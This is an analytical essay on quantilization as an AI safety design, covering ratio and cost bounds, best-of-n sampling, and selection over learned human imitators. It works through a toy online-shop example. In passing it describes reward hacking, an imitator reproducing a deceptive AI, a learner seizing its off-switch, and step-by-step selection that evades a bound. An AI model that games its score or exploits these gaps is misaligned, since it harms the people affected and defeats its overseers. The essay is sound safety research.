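# Does selecting over a learned imitator turn quantilization into ordinary optimization?

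## Quantilization and its safety argument

A quantilizer is a proposed design for AI systems that picks at random among the better-scoring actions a trusted person might take, instead of taking the single best-scoring one. Its safety comes from the trusted person, but in practice a machine-learned model of people has to stand in for that person. Does selecting for high scores from such an imperfect model remove the safety and make the quantilizer no better than ordinary optimization, which takes whichever action scores highest?

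Quantilization is meant for situations where the designer's score is imperfect. Designers can rarely write down a score that captures everything they want, so they use an approximate one, called a proxy utility ($U$). *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects cases where a system did well on the score but badly on what the designer meant. A learning system that played the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its points by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, and never completed the race. Simulated creatures evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

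Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed the quantilizer in 2015 and presented it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, illustrates the worry with a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's remedy was to keep the score but limit how far the system may go to increase it.

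A quantilizer is defined over a list of possible actions, with a proxy utility that ranks them and a base distribution $B$ that gives each action a probability before any selection. In Taylor's main example, $B$ is the human distribution ($H$), the true probabilities with which trusted people would take each action. The designer picks a quantile $q$ between 0 and 1. The quantilizer sorts the actions from highest proxy utility to lowest and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to $q$. It then draws one action at random from that top slice, in proportion to the base probabilities. A smaller $q$ means stronger selection.

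### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has one month to raise the sales of a small online shop, and the base distribution is what a large pool of competent managers, nearly all of them honest, would do in its place. The figures are illustrative, and the numbers derived from them are this report's own calculations, not published results. One of the ten actions has a hidden cost ($c$), which is harm that the proxy utility does not count.

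| Action | Base probability | Proxy utility | Hidden cost | Probability at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge stored cards for orders nobody placed | 0.001 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Launch a product line with a local maker | 0.019 | 60 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Rebuild the checkout page | 0.03 | 50 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Bundle slow sellers with popular goods | 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Offer free delivery | 0.10 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
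| Email past customers | 0.15 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Run a weekend discount | 0.15 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy search advertisements | 0.20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Post more on social media | 0.20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $q = 1$ the top slice is the whole list, so the system behaves like the managers. Its average proxy utility is 19.5 and its average hidden cost is 1 (a one-in-a-thousand chance of a harm of 1,000). At $q = 0.1$ the slice contains the top four actions, whose probabilities add up to 0.1, and each becomes ten times as likely. The average proxy utility rises to 47.4 and the average hidden cost to 10. The maximizer charges the stored cards every time, for a proxy utility of 100 and a hidden cost of 1,000.

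The score minus the cost is 18.5 for the managers, 37.4 for the 0.1-quantilizer and −900 for the maximizer. Moderate selection therefore beats both imitation and maximization in this case, but it is easy to select too strongly. At $q = 0.01$, the quantilizer chooses the fraudulent charge with probability 0.1 and the product line with probability 0.9, for a net result of 64 − 100 = −36. Carey notes that as $q$ approaches zero, the quantilizer ends up choosing the best-scoring action that has any base probability.

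### The ratio bound and the cost bound

Taylor's guarantee rests on one piece of arithmetic. Write $t(a)$ for the part of action $a$'s base probability that falls inside the top slice. For an action well inside the slice $t(a) = B(a)$; for an action on the edge, $t(a)$ is whatever is still needed to bring the total up to $q$; for everything below the edge it is zero. The quantilizer takes action $a$ with probability

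$$Q(a) = \frac{t(a)}{q} \le \frac{B(a)}{q},$$

because $t(a)$ can never exceed $B(a)$. This is the ratio bound: a quantilizer takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as its base distribution does. In the shop, at $q = 0.1$, nothing can become more than ten times as likely as it was among the managers.

The cost bound takes one more line. Multiply both sides by the hidden cost of each action and add up over all actions:

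$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution, so the factor is at most 10 for a system that draws from the top 10% and at most 100 for one that draws from the top 1%. In the shop example, the quantilizer reaches this limit exactly (10 against 1), because the only harmful action is in the top slice. If the harmful action had been "change nothing", the quantilizer would have avoided it altogether. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful, which is most of its appeal.

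The step from the ratio bound to the cost bound needs hidden cost to be zero or more for every action. If some actions carry a negative hidden cost (a benefit that the score misses), the inequality can fail, and the reason is easy to see: the base distribution may look cheap on average only because unscored benefits in some actions offset unscored harms in others, and selection can keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey works out the price. Let $k$ be a limit on the base distribution's average hidden cost, net of benefits, and let no action have a hidden benefit above $b$. The quantilizer's average hidden cost can then reach

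$$\frac{k}{q} + \frac{1-q}{q}\,b.$$

With $q = 0.1$, $k = 1$ and $b = 5$, that comes to 10 + 45 = 55, so the allowance for missing benefits, 45, is larger than the original bound of 10 (own calculation). Carey proves that if hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unbounded, only exact imitation of the base distribution keeps its guarantee. This is a real restriction, since MIRI's own announcement lists base distributions whose ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad as a case where quantilizers do poorly.

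### Why no other strategy does better

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in one setting, and Carey restates the result with a proof. Suppose hidden costs are never negative, and the designer knows only that their average under the base distribution is at most $k$. Then for any limit on the worst-case cost, a quantilizer gets the highest proxy utility of any policy guaranteed to stay within that limit.

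The proof uses an adversary who decides how much harm each action does. For any strategy $S$, the adversary finds the action $a$ with the largest ratio $S(a)/B(a)$, where $B$ is the base distribution, and assigns it harm $k/B(a)$ and every other action none. The base distribution's expected harm is then exactly $k$, and the strategy's is $k$ times its largest ratio. A strategy's worst case therefore depends only on that ratio, and keeping it at or below $k/q$ requires keeping every ratio at or below $1/q$. The highest-scoring strategy within this limit gives the top actions as much probability as the limit allows and the remaining actions none, which is the definition of a quantilizer.

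In the shop example, a cautious designer might skip the rare actions and always bundle slow sellers, the most common action in the top slice. This raises that action's probability from 0.05 to 1, a ratio of 20, and earns 40. A quantilizer with the same largest ratio ($q = 0.05$) earns 54.8 on average (own calculation). By this measure, always taking one sensible action departs further from the managers' behavior than it appears to.

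The result matters more when there are very many possible actions. Carey points out that with a continuum of actions, each one has a base probability of zero, so any system that settles on a single action has no limit on its worst case. This includes systems that maximize a weighted sum of the score and a reward for resembling the demonstrations. The guarantee therefore depends on the random draw.

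The theorem is a worst-case result, though, and a designer who knows something about the harms can do better. For example, a designer who knew about the fraudulent charges would take them off the list. The theorem applies to a designer who cannot say what the harms are but trusts the base distribution.

### The two steps of the safety argument

That trust is a separate matter from the arithmetic, and the argument for quantilizers has two steps that are worth keeping apart.

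The first step is the ratio bound, which holds for any base distribution, whether it comes from careful experts, a random number generator, or a badly broken model. The bound follows from division alone, so it doesn't depend on any empirical facts about people or machine learning.

Step two is the empirical claim that the base distribution is safe because humans rarely do catastrophic things. MIRI's announcement gives examples of what this would rule out. A system tasked with curing cancer might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other fatal illness, and a capable system might seize resources because they are useful. People almost never do such things, so a base distribution built on human behaviour gives them tiny probabilities, which a quantilizer can multiply by at most $1/q$. The same reasoning applies to an old objection to AI systems that settle for "good enough", which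 is that such a system might build a maximizer to do its work for it. If humans would hardly ever do that, a quantilizer will seldom do it either.

The protection depends on both the ratio bound and how rarely humans take catastrophic actions. A 0.01-quantilizer takes any action at most 100 times as often as humans do. If humans take some catastrophic action one time in a million, the quantilizer takes it at most one time in ten thousand. If humans take it one time in fifty, the ratio bound still holds, but it gives a limit of 2, which doesn't constrain a probability.

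Repetition weakens the argument even if the base distribution matches human behavior perfectly, and MIRI's announcement lists repeated games as another weak point. A system that quantilizes at $q = 0.1$ separately on each of six successive decisions can make a particular sequence of six actions up to a million times as likely as humans would (own calculation). The bound then no longer limits the probability of a disastrous sequence that people would produce once in a million tries. Quantilizing once over whole six-step plans lowers the maximum factor to ten, but the system then has to rank whole plans.

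### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on a discussion forum where much of this work appeared, treats the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. There is, however, a close and very common approximation. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a system draws $n$ candidates from a base model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact output distribution. If $F(a)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-$n$ returns $a$ with probability

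$$F(a)^n - F^-(a)^n,$$

provided that no two outputs have the same score.

Best-of-$n$ makes no action more than $n$ times as likely as the base model does, the same cap as a quantilizer with $q = 1/n$. It can return an action only if at least one of the $n$ draws produced it, which has probability at most $n \cdot B(a)$. Beirami and colleagues do not state this bound; it is this report's own derivation. In the shop, best-of-10 picks the fraudulent charge with probability 0.00996, against 0.01 for the 0.1-quantilizer. Its average proxy utility is lower, 42.1 against 47.4, because about 35% of the time all ten draws miss the top tenth of the distribution. The optimality theorem gives reason to expect such a shortfall.

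Developers use best-of-$n$ widely with language models, usually with a learned model of human preferences as the score. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that with a well-chosen $n$ it is optimal for one common goal, maximizing how often a judge prefers the output to one from the base model. They also confirm that too large an $n$ leads to reward hacking, where the selected outputs score highly but are poor. A large $n$ corresponds to a small $q$ in quantilization.

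### Training an imitator and measuring its distance from humans

Developers don't have direct access to the human distribution $H$, so they train an imitator ($M$) on a record of human actions and use it as the base distribution instead. The standard training rule is log-loss, which gives each recorded action $a$ a penalty of $-\ln M(a)$, where $M(a)$ is the probability the model assigned to that action. The penalty is near zero when $M(a)$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $M(a)$ approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty over the record.

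Selection can come before or after this training. For three simulated control tasks, Carey trained quantilizers by ranking human demonstrations and imitating only the highest-ranked ones. Best-of-$n$ with a language model instead selects among samples from an already trained imitator, so the candidates include the model's mistakes.

The usual yardstick for such mistakes is KL divergence, a measure in nats (units of the natural logarithm) of how far one distribution is from another:

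$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{R(a)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions averages the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, weighted by the distribution written first, and swapping the two generally changes the result. With unlimited data, the imitator's average log-loss equals a constant plus $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$, where $H$ is the human distribution and $M$ is the imitator's, so training reduces the divergence in this direction. Because the weights are human probabilities, errors on an action count in proportion to how often humans take it.

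If a model copies humans perfectly except that it gives 1% of its probability to an action no human would ever take, $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$ is about 0.01 nats, which would have little effect on training, while $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,H)$ is infinite. If a model instead gives zero probability to something humans do 1% of the time, $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$ is infinite and $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,H)$ is about 0.01 (own calculations). Log-loss therefore penalises a model very heavily for leaving out human behaviour but only lightly for adding behaviour that is not human.

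Researchers who study selection generally measure how far it moves a system from the base model by the KL divergence, with the system's own distribution as the first argument. Beirami and colleagues show that for best-of-$n$ this divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that earlier work had taken to be exact. For $n = 10$ the formula gives 1.40 nats, while the actual divergence in the shop example is 1.37, compared with 2.30 for the 0.1-quantilizer (own calculations). If selection makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base model, the divergence is at most $\ln(1/q)$. A small divergence does not guarantee a small ratio for every action, because the divergence is an average and can stay small while one rare action becomes thousands of times more likely.

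When the imitator $M$ replaces $H$ as the base distribution, step one still holds. The quantilizer takes no action more than $1/q$ times as often as $M$ does, and its expected hidden cost is at most $1/q$ times that of $M$. Step two may fail, because it relied on the fact that humans almost never do something catastrophic. $M$ may give catastrophic actions a higher probability than humans do, and the training rule does little to prevent this.

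## What it would mean for quantilization to reduce to ordinary optimization

People who claim that a learned imitator ruins quantilization can mean several things by it, and some are much easier to defend than others. The argument behind the claim has four premises:

1. The designers trusted human behavior, not a model of it.
2. The model gives some probability to actions that no human would take.
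3. Selecting for high proxy utility raises the share of those actions.
4. The system's output then comes from optimizing a proxy against a flawed model.

The conclusion is that quantilization has lost its safety rationale.

### How well the premises hold

The premise about trust describes Taylor's reasoning correctly. Her cost bound is reassuring because people rarely do catastrophic things, and nobody has the same long experience with models of people. Practical proposals use a model all the same. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), describes a way to train an approximate quantilizer. Write $S$ for the system in training, $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for sampled actions and $s(x_i)$ for their scores. At one extreme setting, the training goal is to maximize

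$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(x_i) \;-\; \log \max_i \frac{S(x_i)}{M(x_i)}.$$

The second term penalizes the largest ratio between the system's probabilities and those of a reference distribution $M$. The post passes on a suggestion that $M$ be a trained estimate of what a human would do. The formula does not include the true human distribution $H$.

It is also unclear what a perfect model would look like. A very good predictor of one person might assign nearly all its probability to a single next action, which leaves almost nothing to select from. A poor predictor spreads its probability more widely, but that spread reflects gaps in its information more than anything about the person. One solution is to vary which plans occur to the person, since people often pass over a good plan only because they never thought of it. The shop example avoids the problem because its base distribution is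 a large pool of managers who differ from one another.

The premise that the model gives inhuman actions some probability is almost certainly true. Neural networks that turn scores into probabilities in the standard way give every possible output a probability above zero, and giving inhuman actions a little probability barely raises log-loss. But the premise holds whether that probability is one in fifty or one in a trillion. At $q = 0.01$, an action with a probability of one in fifty can fill the whole top slice, while an action with a probability of one in a trillion stays negligible.

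The premise about selection is false as worded, because selection raises the share only of errors that score well. Suppose people steer a humanoid robot by joystick and make coffee about half the time. A model trained on their movements will sometimes produce movements that no person would make, and nearly all of those will leave the robot twitching on the floor. If the robot twitches in a tenth of its attempts and otherwise copies people, it makes coffee 45% of the time. A 0.25-quantilizer that scores attempts by whether coffee appears then draws only from the successful ones, so it never selects the twitching (own calculation). The dangerous errors are the exploitable ones, which score well and also do harm.

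A quantilizer draws at random from the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of the model's probability. The last premise overreaches by calling this "optimizing against a flawed model", which suggests a search through all the model's errors for the highest-scoring one. Best-of-$n$ sampling is also too limited for such a search, since a hundred draws contain a given one-in-a-million error about once in ten thousand tries, however high that error would score (own calculation).

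With those repairs, the premises support the claim that selection can concentrate harmful errors. Whether quantilization then loses its safety rationale depends on what it means for it to reduce to ordinary optimization.

### Three readings of the conclusion

The strongest reading, the same-choice reading, is that the quantilizer always picks the action a maximizer would pick. This fails whenever the imitator gives the top-scoring action a probability below $q$, because the ratio bound then prevents the quantilizer from choosing that action every time. It holds when that probability is $q$ or more, and in the limit as $q$ approaches zero. A single counterexample at a realistic $q$ would refute it as a general claim.

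A more modest claim is that no useful bound on harm relative to humans survives (the no-useful-bound reading). The ratio bound relative to the imitator always survives, so "useful" needs a definition. A fair standard is that the bound is low enough to act on and that the designers can work it out without knowing which actions are harmful. Refuting this reading would require a proof that any extra probability the imitator gives to harmful actions, compared with humans, is small relative to $q$.

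Steve Byrnes's *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes a scheme that is meant to have a guarantee of this kind. In Kosoy's scheme, the AI assists a person for an hour at a time. Suppose the person is 99% confident that she will not fall into a trap, meaning an irreversible failure, within the next hour, and that this confidence is well calibrated. Her own behavior then leads to a trap at most 1% of the time. The AI draws five samples from its model of what she might do in that hour and picks the one it predicts will leave her most optimistic about eventual success. The chance of a trap is now at most 5%.

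That figure assumes a perfect model of her. Kosoy's proof would instead rely on an upper limit on the model's inaccuracy, so the figure would depend on that limit. If the model can overstate the probability of traps by 0.1 percentage points, the 5% becomes 5.5%. If it can overstate it by ten points, the 5% becomes 55% (own calculations), which is too high for anyone to let the system take over.

On the last reading, the no-grounds reading, the reason for trusting the quantilizer is gone even if some bound survives, because the bound is now relative to a model, and the fact that people rarely cause catastrophes is not a fact about the model. This reading could be true of a system that never does any harm. If an imitator happened to copy the managers perfectly but nobody could check that it did, a quantilizer built on it would keep every guarantee Taylor proved, and its owners would still have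 no good reason to rely on them. Refuting the no-grounds reading requires a separate reason to trust the imitator.

A small change to the shop example shows how the same-choice reading differs from the no-useful-bound reading. Suppose the imitator copies the managers except that it moves 0.004 of probability from "change nothing" to sending invoices for goods nobody ordered, which no manager would do. Sending these invoices has a proxy utility of 90 and a hidden cost of 1,000. All the figures are illustrative, and those in the last two columns were calculated for this report.

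| Action | Managers | Imitator | Quantilizer over the imitator, q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge stored cards for orders nobody placed | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Send invoices for goods nobody ordered | 0 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Launch a product line with a local maker | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change nothing | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |
| The other seven actions | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

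The quantilizer agrees with the maximizer only one time in ten, and half the time it does something harmless, so it does not reduce to ordinary optimization in the sense of making the same choices. Yet its average hidden cost is 500. A designer working from the managers' record would have multiplied their average cost of 1 by $1/q$ and computed a limit of 100, a fifth of the actual figure. The designer could not have found this error from the managers' record. Training would hardly have corrected the imitator's mistake either, because that mistake adds only about 0.004 nats to $\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M)$. If the imitator had given the invoices a probability of 0.009 instead of 0.004, the average hidden cost would have been 1,000.

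A quantilizer can also match a maximizer without doing harm, so agreement between them is alarming only if the maximizer's choice is bad. Suppose we remove both frauds from the list and give their probability to "change nothing". The top-scoring action is then the product line, with a probability of 0.019. Because that exceeds 0.01, a 0.01-quantilizer launches the product line every time, as a maximizer restricted to the same list would, and does no harm.

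### An optimizer with seven bits of output

A separate argument on the Alignment Forum seems at first to support the same-choice reading, though it doesn't mention imitators. According to this argument, a quantilizer is in practice a perfect optimizer whose output must fit into about $\log_2(1/q)$ bits, up to an additive constant. The post dismisses quantilizers as a failure because MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its input and output and was not satisfied with the idea.

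The equivalence is about how well the two systems score, and the argument for it has two halves. One half starts with an optimizer that picks the best strategy it can describe in at most $n$ bits. Suppose the base distribution gives a strategy that takes $n$ bits to specify a probability of about $2^{-n}$, so that the optimizer's choice has roughly that probability. A quantilizer whose $q$ is no larger than the probability of that choice must then draw either the same strategy or one that scores at least as well.

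The other half starts with the quantilizer. A pseudo-random generator, which is a short program that always produces the same random-looking sequence, can list samples from the base distribution in a fixed order. About one sample in $2^n$ belongs to the top $2^{-n}$ of the distribution, so a list a few times $2^n$ entries long will almost certainly contain one. The optimizer only needs to output that entry's position, which takes a few more than $n$ bits.

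For $q = 0.01$, the optimizer has $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits. Seven bits can specify one of 128 positions in a list of samples, and a list of that length contains at least one sample from the top 1% with a probability of 72%. Ten bits allow a list of 1,024 samples, which raises the probability to 99.997% (own calculations). The "few more" bits are therefore about three, plus those needed to describe the generator.

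Seven bits are enough to specify a single character of plain text. An optimizer that may send only one character to the outside world is far more limited than an ordinary optimizer, which can output a plan of any length. So, if anything, the equivalence counts against the same-choice reading for a single decision at moderate $q$. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, another forum post, considers whether so few bits are worthwhile for a designer who quantilizes over a generative model, which produces samples resembling its training data. The post concludes that quantilizing adds so little optimization, and reduces safety so much, that a bigger model trained for longer would probably be more competitive.

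The equivalence also assumes a base distribution in which a strategy's probability falls with the length of its description. The post's argument requires an encoding rich enough that a strategy can be a computer program, or an instruction to walk to a computer and type one in. In such a distribution, the probability of "write a maximizer and run it" depends on the length of the shortest such program, regardless of how reluctant people are to do it.

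An imitator of humans does not fit this description, because its probabilities track what people do, and actions with short descriptions can still be rare. "Charge every stored card" is a very short instruction, yet honest managers almost never follow it. The half of the argument that starts from the limited optimizer therefore fails, because the best short strategy may have a tiny probability under the imitator, so a 0.01-quantilizer may almost never choose it.

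The half that starts from the quantilizer still holds, because a pseudo-random generator can list samples from an imitator as well as from anything else. The whole design can then be pictured as an imitator of humans plus a perfect optimizer that can choose only the imitator's random seed. The optimizer gets two bits to choose the seed at $q = 0.25$ and nearly seven at $q = 0.01$.

Changing the code to give each action a description of about $\log_2(1/M(a))$ bits restores the other half. Actions that are likely under the imitator then have short descriptions. With an imitator that copies the managers perfectly, the product line takes 5.7 bits and the fraud, charging the stored cards, takes just under ten. An optimizer limited to seven bits cannot specify the fraud, so it launches the product line every time, with a hidden cost of 0. The 0.01-quantilizer commits the fraud one time in ten,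 for an average hidden cost of 100. An optimizer limited to ten bits commits it every time, for a hidden cost of 1,000 (own calculations).

So three extra bits, which count as a negligible constant in the equivalence, can be the difference between a harmless system and a fraudulent one. Errors in the imitator have the same effect as extra bits, because they shorten the descriptions of actions that should have long ones. No number of bits would be enough to reach the invoice scheme in a code built from the managers' true probabilities, but the flawed imitator assigns it a probability of 0.004, so eight bits are enough.

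### Human-like steps that serve another purpose

The bit count looks much less reassuring over many decisions. At $q = 0.01$, a hundred separate decisions give the optimizer up to 664 bits (own calculation), about as much as a sentence of plain text and enough to convey something quite specific. In chess, for example, a system that always plays a move the user might have found on a lucky day will play far better over a whole game than the user could, though no single move would look out of character.

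A comment on Byrnes's post turns this into an objection to quantilization itself. The commenter considers quantilization safe as long as it amounts to a slightly "lucky" imitation of a human, but thinks that pushing it too hard produces an unaligned intelligence that acts on the world by "picking human-like behaviors that serve its purposes". The commenter adds that "too hard" might not be very hard if the system quantilizes step by step rather than once over a long-term policy.

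This objection applies even if the imitator has no flaws. Every action can be one that people really take, with roughly the right probability, while the proxy determines where the sequence leads. If the quantilizer ranks whole plans, the ratio bound keeps an outcome rare when people would almost never set out to reach it. But if it ranks single steps by how far they advance a distant goal, none of the steps has to be rare among humans, and the whole sequence can become up to $(1/q)^n$ times likelier over $n$ steps, a bound that soon becomes too loose to rule anything out. This is the best case for the same-choice reading, because over many small decisions the system may get most of what a maximizer would achieve without ever doing anything that looks odd.

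The purposes depend on the score, though. The commenter notes that Kosoy's scheme avoids the problem of repeated steps by relying on the human to judge expected success. Each hour, the AI selects for the person's own assessment at the end of that hour, and it has no distant goal of its own to steer toward. This only partly solves the problem for a learned system. Byrnes explains that the AI has to predict both what the person will do and how she will later assess it, so the base distribution and the score both come from a model. A consistent bias in the predicted assessments would push every hour's selection in the same direction.

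### Reasons to trust an imitator anyway

Counting bits doesn't refute the no-grounds reading, because that reading is not about which actions the system picks. The natural objection to it is that imitators deserve some trust in their own right. Cohen and Hutter make this case for the worst outcome in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which depend on a hypothetical subroutine inside the imitator.

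Byrnes worries about something close to that. To predict the idea a skilled person is about to have, he argues, an AI must come up with the idea independently. He thinks this takes a learner that is rewarded for fruitful thoughts, sets itself subgoals and plans ahead, and that such a learner would by default find it useful to seize control of its off-switch. If he is right, the imitator's errors need not be random noise, and proofs that limit those errors will fail until someone deals with the learner's goals directly. Kosoy, whose replies appear in the post, agrees that this sort of learning is needed and says she is trying to formalize it, but denies that it invalidates her approach. Byrnes rates his confidence in the post as low.

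Even if Cohen and Hutter are right, their conclusion is about an imitator, and a quantilizer adds selection. How much this weakens the reassurance depends on the kind of doubt that remains. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. If every imitator has that chance of producing a catastrophic action each time it acts, a 0.01-quantilizer can raise it to one in ten. If instead one imitator in a thousand is thoroughly bad and the rest never produce a catastrophic action, the chance stays at one in a thousand, because the good ones have no catastrophic actions to select (own calculations). Arguments about what happens inside an imitator mostly address the second kind of doubt, while the training errors that KL divergence measures fall under the first.

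Testing could also provide grounds for trust, but it would require many samples. Suppose the designers want a 0.01-quantilizer to act catastrophically at most once in ten thousand decisions. The ratio bound guarantees this if the imitator acts catastrophically at most once in a million. To be 95% confident of that from samples alone, the designers need about three million independent samples with no catastrophic actions (own calculation), and a reviewer who would have recognized any that occurred.

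## Which of an imitator's errors selection can exploit

Reviewing three million samples would be less daunting if the reviewers knew which errors to look for. Most of an imitator's mistakes do no damage in a quantilizer, because the proxy utility ranks them too low for the quantilizer to pick them. The ones that matter meet three conditions at once:

1. The imitator makes the action more likely than humans do, so $M(a) > H(a)$.
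2. The proxy utility ranks the action high enough to reach the top slice.
3. The action does harm, so $c(a) > 0$.

An action that meets all three conditions is an exploitable error. The error mass ($\varepsilon$) is the total probability the imitator gives to such actions.

Whether an error meets the ranking condition depends on $q$. Suppose the shop's imitator sometimes proposes writing fake customer reviews, with a proxy utility of 45. At $q = 0.1$ the top slice reaches down to bundling, which scores 40, so it includes fake reviews. At $q = 0.01$ the slice ends partway through the product line, which scores 60, so fake reviews are never selected. Stronger selection therefore allows fewer kinds of error but makes the remaining ones more frequent.

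The error mass also slightly overstates the imitator's error. If managers commit some fraud once in a thousand tries and the imitator commits it three times in a thousand, the error mass includes all three, although managers would have committed one of them. This makes no difference for actions that humans never take.

### Four cases

The table applies the three conditions to four things that the shop's imitator might propose. All are illustrative.

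| Proposal | Likelier than among managers? | High proxy utility? | Harmful? | Exploitable error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sales plan that breaks off into repeated words | Yes | No | No | No |
| A sound delivery schedule that no manager would work out | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Charging stored cards, exactly as often as managers do | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sending invoices for goods nobody ordered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

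Selection removes errors like the broken plan and the coffee-making robot's twitching if the proxy gives nonsense a low score. A proxy that is itself a learned model may fail to do this, because its training data has gaps too.

The delivery schedule is an error only in the sense that people would not have produced it. Selection makes it more common, which benefits the shop. But to the designers it looks much like the invoice scheme, because both score well and neither appears in any record of what managers do. They differ only in the harm the invoice scheme does, which the proxy doesn't measure. A rule that excluded every plan that people would not have produced would prevent the fraud but also rule out the schedule.

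*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes how a language model's imitation can change gradually as selection gets stronger. Asked for a biologist's research plan under mild selection, the model might imitate a very capable biologist who could plausibly be alive today. Under stronger selection, it might imitate the same biologist having the best insight of her life, a more capable biologist than anyone likely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a good and brilliant biologist. A high score for the research plan would not distinguish the biologist's best insight, which is rare but human, from the imitation of a deceptive AI, which is an exploitable error.

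Charging the stored cards is harmful and scores well, but it is not an imitation error, because some managers are dishonest and the imitator copies them correctly. Better training would not fix this. The remedy is to choose better managers or to select less strongly.

To sort cases this way, the designers must first decide who the trusted humans are. The forum post proposes prompting a language model with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to do the task, and notes that the model may then imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. Such people do write text. If $H$ covers everyone whose text went into the training data, the model has copied them faithfully, but if $H$ covers only people the designers would trust, the same output is an exploitable error, because the model has made bad behavior too likely. A commenter on the post expects most of the danger to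 come from training data that was never safe, and expects the trade-off between filtering and safety to matter much less.

That leaves the invoice scheme, which is harmful, scores well and comes only from the model. How much probability an imitator gives to such actions is an empirical question. One reason to expect some is the plausible assumption that high-scoring actions tend to be ones people rarely take, so the imitator has little data on them.

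### Why training hardly penalizes the invoice scheme

Suppose the imitator is a mixture,

$$M = (1-\varepsilon)\,H + \varepsilon E,$$

where $E$ is a distribution over harmful, high-scoring actions that no human takes. For every action that humans do take, $M(a)$ is $(1-\varepsilon)H(a)$, so the ratio $H(a)/M(a)$ is always $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M) = \sum_a H(a)\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon} = -\ln(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon.$$

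The result does not contain $E$, so an imitator that puts 0.4% of its probability on gibberish gets the same loss on every human action as one that puts 0.4% on invoice fraud, as long as both take that probability from the same actions. Developers cannot distinguish the two with any amount of human data, whether they train on it or hold it back for testing, because each record only lets them measure the probability that the model gives to something a human did.

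The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(M\,\|\,H)$, is infinite in both cases, but developers can't simply train on it instead. To compute it, they would need $H(a)$ for each action the model produces, and a record of human actions doesn't contain those values.

Held-out human data could in principle show that an imitator gives too little probability to what humans do, but even that is hard. In the shop, a perfect imitator would average a log-loss of 2.011 nats, because managers differ and nobody can predict them exactly. The imitator that sends fake invoices averages 2.015. On 1,000 held-out records, chance moves the average by about 0.017 nats, four times the gap (own calculations). A real developer also wouldn't know the 2.011 figure.

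The loss is even less informative for long outputs. Developers usually measure a language model's loss per token (a word or a piece of one). If a model had a one-in-100,000 chance at each token of permanently departing from human behavior, about 1% of its 1,000-token plans would end up non-human, but this would add only about 0.00001 nats per token to the loss (own calculation). More data and larger models do reduce errors like this, but log-loss gives no extra weight to the errors that do harm.

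### Looking at the model's own samples

Samples from the model are informative where human records are not, because a draw from $M$ lands in $E$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The invoice scheme has a probability of 0.004, so 748 samples have a 95% chance of containing it at least once. If the developers rank these samples by proxy utility and read only the top seven, they will find the scheme just as reliably, because only charging stored cards ranks higher, and that is rarer (own calculations).

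Reviewers can likewise skip most of the three million samples needed to rule out a one-in-a-million catastrophe. A 0.01-quantilizer picks only from the top 1% of its imitator's distribution, ranked by score, so any errors it can exploit are in that 1%. Reviewers therefore need to read only about 30,000 samples (own calculation), which is a lot but feasible.

Developers can also automate part of the job. They can train a classifier to tell human records from model samples, using equal numbers of each. The best possible classifier would say that action $a$ came from the model with probability

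$$\frac{M(a)}{M(a)+H(a)},$$

which is one half wherever the imitator is accurate and 1 for the fake invoices. This estimates the very ratio that the loss on human data leaves out. But the classifier would flag the delivery schedule just as strongly, so a person still has to decide which flagged proposals are harmful.

That judgment is the weak point of the procedure. Almost anyone would recognize invoice fraud, but a model imitating a deceptive AI would write its proposals to look sound, and reviewers might pass them every time. Drawing more samples doesn't help with errors that the reviewers can't recognize.

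### When the imitator lacks a human skill

An imitator can also fail to do what people do, which indirectly affects exploitable errors. In Taylor's example, a person and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't solve it the way the person does. If the AI learns to imitate how the person fills in the grid, it will usually fail to solve the puzzle. A quantilizer that draws on this imitation is unlikely to solve it unless the designers select very strongly, even though the person and the AI could each solve it alone.

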